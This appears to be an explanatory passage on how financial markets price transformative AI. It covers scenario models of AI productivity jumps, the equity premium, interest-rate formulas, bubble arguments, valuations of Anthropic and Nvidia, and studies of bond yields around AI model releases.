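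Suppose these companies expect at least to break even. They would then want more equipment only if each machine had become more productive, and in the model the amount they want rises in proportion to productivity. Wachter and Wachter assume that a quarter of the equipment wears out or becomes obsolete each year. If the $155 billion spent in 2022 was just enough to replace that quarter, the companies had about $620 billion of equipment to begin with. Spending $2,452 billion between 2024 and 2027 then makes sense only if productivity in the AI sector has risen by a factor of about 2.7.

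Wachter and Wachter then assume a 50 percent chance of another jump of the same size in each of 2029 and 2030.

| Further jumps | Name of the scenario | Probability | Extra GDP by 2030 | AI's share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Moderate | 25% | 5.4% | 8% |
| One | Transformative | 50% | 19.7% | 19% |
| Two | Singularity | 25% | 58.2% | 38.7% |

Wachter and Wachter assumed these probabilities. They chose 50 percent because it represents the greatest uncertainty about whether a jump will happen. Even their singularity is mild by the standards of this debate, since more than 60 percent of output would still come from outside the AI sector.

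The factor of 2.7 measures what managers seem to believe, and they could be wrong. Telecommunications companies laid far more optical fibre in the late 1990s than customers turned out to need. Each company may also be spending as though it will beat the others, so Wachter and Wachter repeat the calculation for each one as if it expected to be the only survivor. The required rise in productivity is still a factor of 2.0 for Amazon and 6.1 for Oracle. Rivalry alone is therefore less likely to explain the spending, but the companies could still all be too optimistic.

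Other economists expect much less. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, includes a modest scenario in which AI adds less than half a percentage point to GDP growth by 2030. In Wachter and Wachter's moderate scenario, AI adds an average of 0.8 points a year from 2024 to 2030.

#### The equity premium

The equity premium is the extra return that investors demand for holding shares instead of safe bonds. Wachter and Wachter write in their abstract that this premium rises by about 3 percentage points, but that figure applies only in the limit where AI has become the whole economy. With their 2030 figures for AI's share of output and a risk aversion of 3, the premium rises by 0.03 to 0.6 percentage points.

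Wachter and Wachter assume that everyone benefits from the boom. Shares then pay most when people least need the money, so investors want a higher return for holding them. In Chen's model, the boom makes the typical investor poorer, so AI shares work as insurance. Investors accept a lower return on them, which makes them expensive. Whether the extreme scenarios should make AI shares cheap or expensive relative to their expected profits therefore depends heavily on who else gets rich.

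### How faster growth can lower share prices

Growth also affects share prices through interest rates. People who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, so lenders can charge more. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, use a standard formula for this:

r = ρ + g/σ

Here r is the interest rate after inflation, ρ is how impatient people are, and g is the growth rate of consumption. The elasticity of intertemporal substitution, σ, measures how willing people are to shift spending between years when interest rates change. If ρ is 1 percent and σ is 1, the interest rate is 2 percent when consumption grows 1 percent a year and 31 percent when it grows 30 percent a year.

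At 2 percent interest, $100 due in ten years is worth $82 today. At 31 percent, it is worth less than $7. A company's profits in ten years would have to be about 12 times as high to make up for the change in interest rates. But after ten years of growth at 30 percent, the whole economy would be about 12 times as large as it would have been at 1 percent. A company that merely kept pace with the economy would therefore be worth roughly the same as before.

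The two effects cancel here because σ is 1. Chow and colleagues say economists usually put σ between 0.2 and 2, and its value determines whether faster growth is good or bad for the average share. The price-dividend ratio is roughly 1/(r − g) for a company whose dividends grow as fast as the economy forever.

| Elasticity (σ) | Ratio if growth is 1% | Ratio if growth is 1.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 | 40 |
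| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 200 | 400 |

When the elasticity σ is 0.5, people strongly prefer steady spending, so they try to bring some of their future wealth forward, and interest rates rise by more than growth does. Wachter and Wachter set σ at exactly 1, which keeps the value of a claim on all the economy's consumption at 49.5 times yearly consumption in all their scenarios. Because of that assumption, their model can't be used to determine whether an AI boom would make the stock market as a whole more expensive relative to what it pays out.

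An AI developer could still do well, since its profits might grow much faster than the economy. But the rise in interest rates would hurt it more than most companies, because it expects most of its profits far in the future. The possibility of extinction also raises interest rates, since people who may not be alive later have less reason to save, but it doesn't raise anyone's profits. Because good news about the arrival of powerful AI could move share prices either way, Chow and colleagues consider them a poor guide to when investors expect it.

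### Prices that fall but leave something behind

People who call AI shares a bubble usually mean that the price is too high for what the companies will earn. Caballero (2026) argues in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* that prices can be too high and still change the economy permanently.

In Caballero's model, investors start out too optimistic about the return on AI equipment. High share prices encourage companies to build more data centres, which pushes up interest rates. As AI does more of the work, more income goes to the owners of capital, who save more of their income than workers do. These extra savings eventually lower interest rates enough to make it worth keeping all the new equipment running.

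The economy can settle in either of two states, one with little AI equipment and one with a lot. It wouldn't move from the first to the second if investors were realistic from the start. Excessive optimism can move it there, but only if investors take long enough to notice their mistake. If share prices fall too soon, investment collapses and the economy returns to the first state.

When the boom succeeds, workers end up with higher wages but a smaller share of income, and the investors who paid for it lose money when share prices fall. High prices don't last in the model because the richer economy has more AI equipment, but each unit has the same price after the boom as before it. Someone who bought at the peak could therefore lose money even if they were right that AI would transform the economy.

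The earlier railway example fits this pattern fairly well, but AI equipment doesn't last nearly as long as track. At Wachter and Wachter's rate of depreciation, less than a quarter of today's chips would still be useful after five years. Unless companies kept replacing the chips, the boom would leave behind mainly buildings, power stations and knowledge. In Caballero's model they do replace them, because savings remain plentiful. If AI profits went to companies or governments that spent them, funding might never become cheap.

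### Whether today's prices need an extreme scenario

Anthropic was worth about $2 trillion when its shares began trading in November 2026. To give investors a return of 10 percent a year, it would have to be worth $5.2 trillion ten years later. If it then traded at 25 times its yearly profit, it would have to be earning about $207 billion a year.

If Anthropic's profit margin rose to 25 percent, it would need yearly sales of around $830 billion, 12 times the rate in the third quarter of 2026. Sales would have to grow by 29 percent a year for a decade. If the margin stayed at the recent 11 percent, Anthropic would need yearly sales of about $1.9 trillion, which is still less than 2 percent of what the world produces in a year today.

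Few companies have ever managed anything like this, and competition could easily prevent it. But it would still be an ordinary kind of success, though a very large one. Investors can justify the price without believing that anyone will own a galaxy, that one company will grow faster than the rest of the world, or that machines will replace all labour.

The case is stronger still for companies that already make large profits from AI. Nvidia's revenue reached $81.6 billion in a single quarter, $75.2 billion of it from data centres (Wang and Chen, 2026, *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*). Wang and Chen conclude that sales support much of the value of the largest listed suppliers. Bubble-like prices are more common among private developers of AI models, AI applications with thin profits, and speculative data-centre projects.

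Wang and Chen also explain why nobody can prove that a share is overpriced. Anyone who says so relies on a model of what the share should be worth, and the model may be wrong instead of the price. For example, a sceptic might leave out a small chance of enormous profits, then mistake the part of the price that reflects it for a bubble.

### What prices reveal about the probability

Wachter and Wachter infer the probability of a jump in AI productivity from share prices. In May 2026 the S&P 500's dividends were about 1.06 percent of its price. If investors want a return of 8 percent after inflation, they must expect dividends to grow by about 7 percent a year. Wachter and Wachter attribute all of this growth to AI. Each jump multiplies AI productivity by 2.7, so a 4 percent chance of a jump in each year after 2030 would produce the expected growth.

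The 8 percent includes an assumed equity premium of 5 percent. If investors accepted a premium of 3 percent, the same prices would imply dividend growth of less than 5 percent a year and a yearly chance of under 3 percent. The method also applies the AI sector's growth to an index that includes banks, supermarkets and oil companies. The 4 percent chance is better understood as the figure that makes the model fit the stock market than as investors' actual estimate.

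We can't work out four unknown numbers from a single price. Even if we knew that a tenth of a share's price came from one extreme scenario in which it would pay 1,000 times today's price, the probability we inferred for that scenario would still depend on how investors expected to fare in it and whether they expected to be paid. The figures below assume logarithmic utility.

| What happens to the investor | Implied probability if claims are fully honoured | Implied probability if half is honoured |
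|---|---|---|
| Becomes 1,000 times richer | 10% | 20% |
| Becomes 10 times richer | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Loses half of their consumption | 0.005% | 0.01% |

The highest of these probabilities is 4,000 times the lowest, although the share price is the same in every case.

#### Bonds

Government bonds are easier to interpret, because the payment is fixed and only the weight can change. In an online post that preceded their paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that interest rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were too low for investors to be expecting transformative AI, so either it was a long way off or markets were badly wrong. Rates have not moved decisively since. American 30-year inflation-protected bonds paid about 2.7 percent in 2026. In March, Halperin was still discussing why interest rates did not reflect Silicon Valley's expectations (Mercatus Center, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic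 Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, 2026). In August, Klein argued in *AI, Productivity, and Rates* (2026) that, judging by the 1990s, rates were too low even for an ordinary productivity boom that lasted.

Low interest rates are good evidence that investors as a group are not confident of explosive growth, but investors could still see a modest chance of it. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that, 30 years from now, people will be either dead or so rich that an extra dollar means nothing to them. A bond that pays only in year 30 would lose 10 percent of its value, but spread over 30 years, this raises its yearly interest rate by only about 0.35 percentage points. A rate of 2.7 percent would imply a chance of about 18 percent if the normal rate were 2 percent, but only about 6 percent if the normal rate were 2.5 percent. Nobody knows the normal rate precisely enough to choose between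 these estimates.

Interest rates might not rise at all if the gains from AI went to a few people. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes a paper by the economist Caleb Maresca. In his model, AI raises growth from 2 to 11 percent a year, the safe interest rate falls to near zero, and the equity premium rises from 6 percent to more than 20 percent. This is roughly the world Trammell and Patel describe, and in Maresca's model someone looking only at bond yields would see little sign of it coming.

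#### How markets react to new models

Andrews and Farboodi studied how markets moved when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model, using 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025. Interest rates on long-term American government bonds fell around the releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points on some bonds, and were still lower six weeks later.

Andrews and Farboodi used Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events, to tell good news from bad. The fall was concentrated around the 17 releases during which forecasters moved their predicted date for general AI earlier. The statistical evidence is stronger for the three weeks on either side of a release than for six, and it rests on only 30 dates. But the pattern remained when they controlled for other economic news, and it kept the same direction when they dropped any three releases.

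According to Chow and colleagues' formula, faster AI progress should have raised interest rates. In a simple model in which everyone shares the economy's gains and losses, the fall in rates means that an average release lowered either expected growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 percentage points. It would be strange for good news about AI to have either effect.

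Andrews and Farboodi consider several other explanations. AI might shift wealth away from the people whose savings set bond prices, as in Maresca's model, or towards rich people who save more, as in Caballero's. Faster growth might make it easier for the American government to repay its debts, so that lenders accept a lower rate. Their data can't distinguish between them.

Share prices were even less informative. Neither the S&P 500 nor Nvidia moved much differently from usual around the releases, apart from short periods several weeks beforehand. Investors may already have expected the new models. Higher expected profits and a lower weight on them may also have cancelled out, as in the example where everyone gets rich.

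Andrews and Farboodi cite a later study by Björkegren, which found that interest rates fell around releases of closed models, which only their developer can run, but rose around releases of open-weight models. We would expect this if investors thought open models would spread the gains widely and closed ones would concentrate them. If they do think so, ordinary savers have a reason to hold shares in closed developers as insurance, even at prices that look too high.
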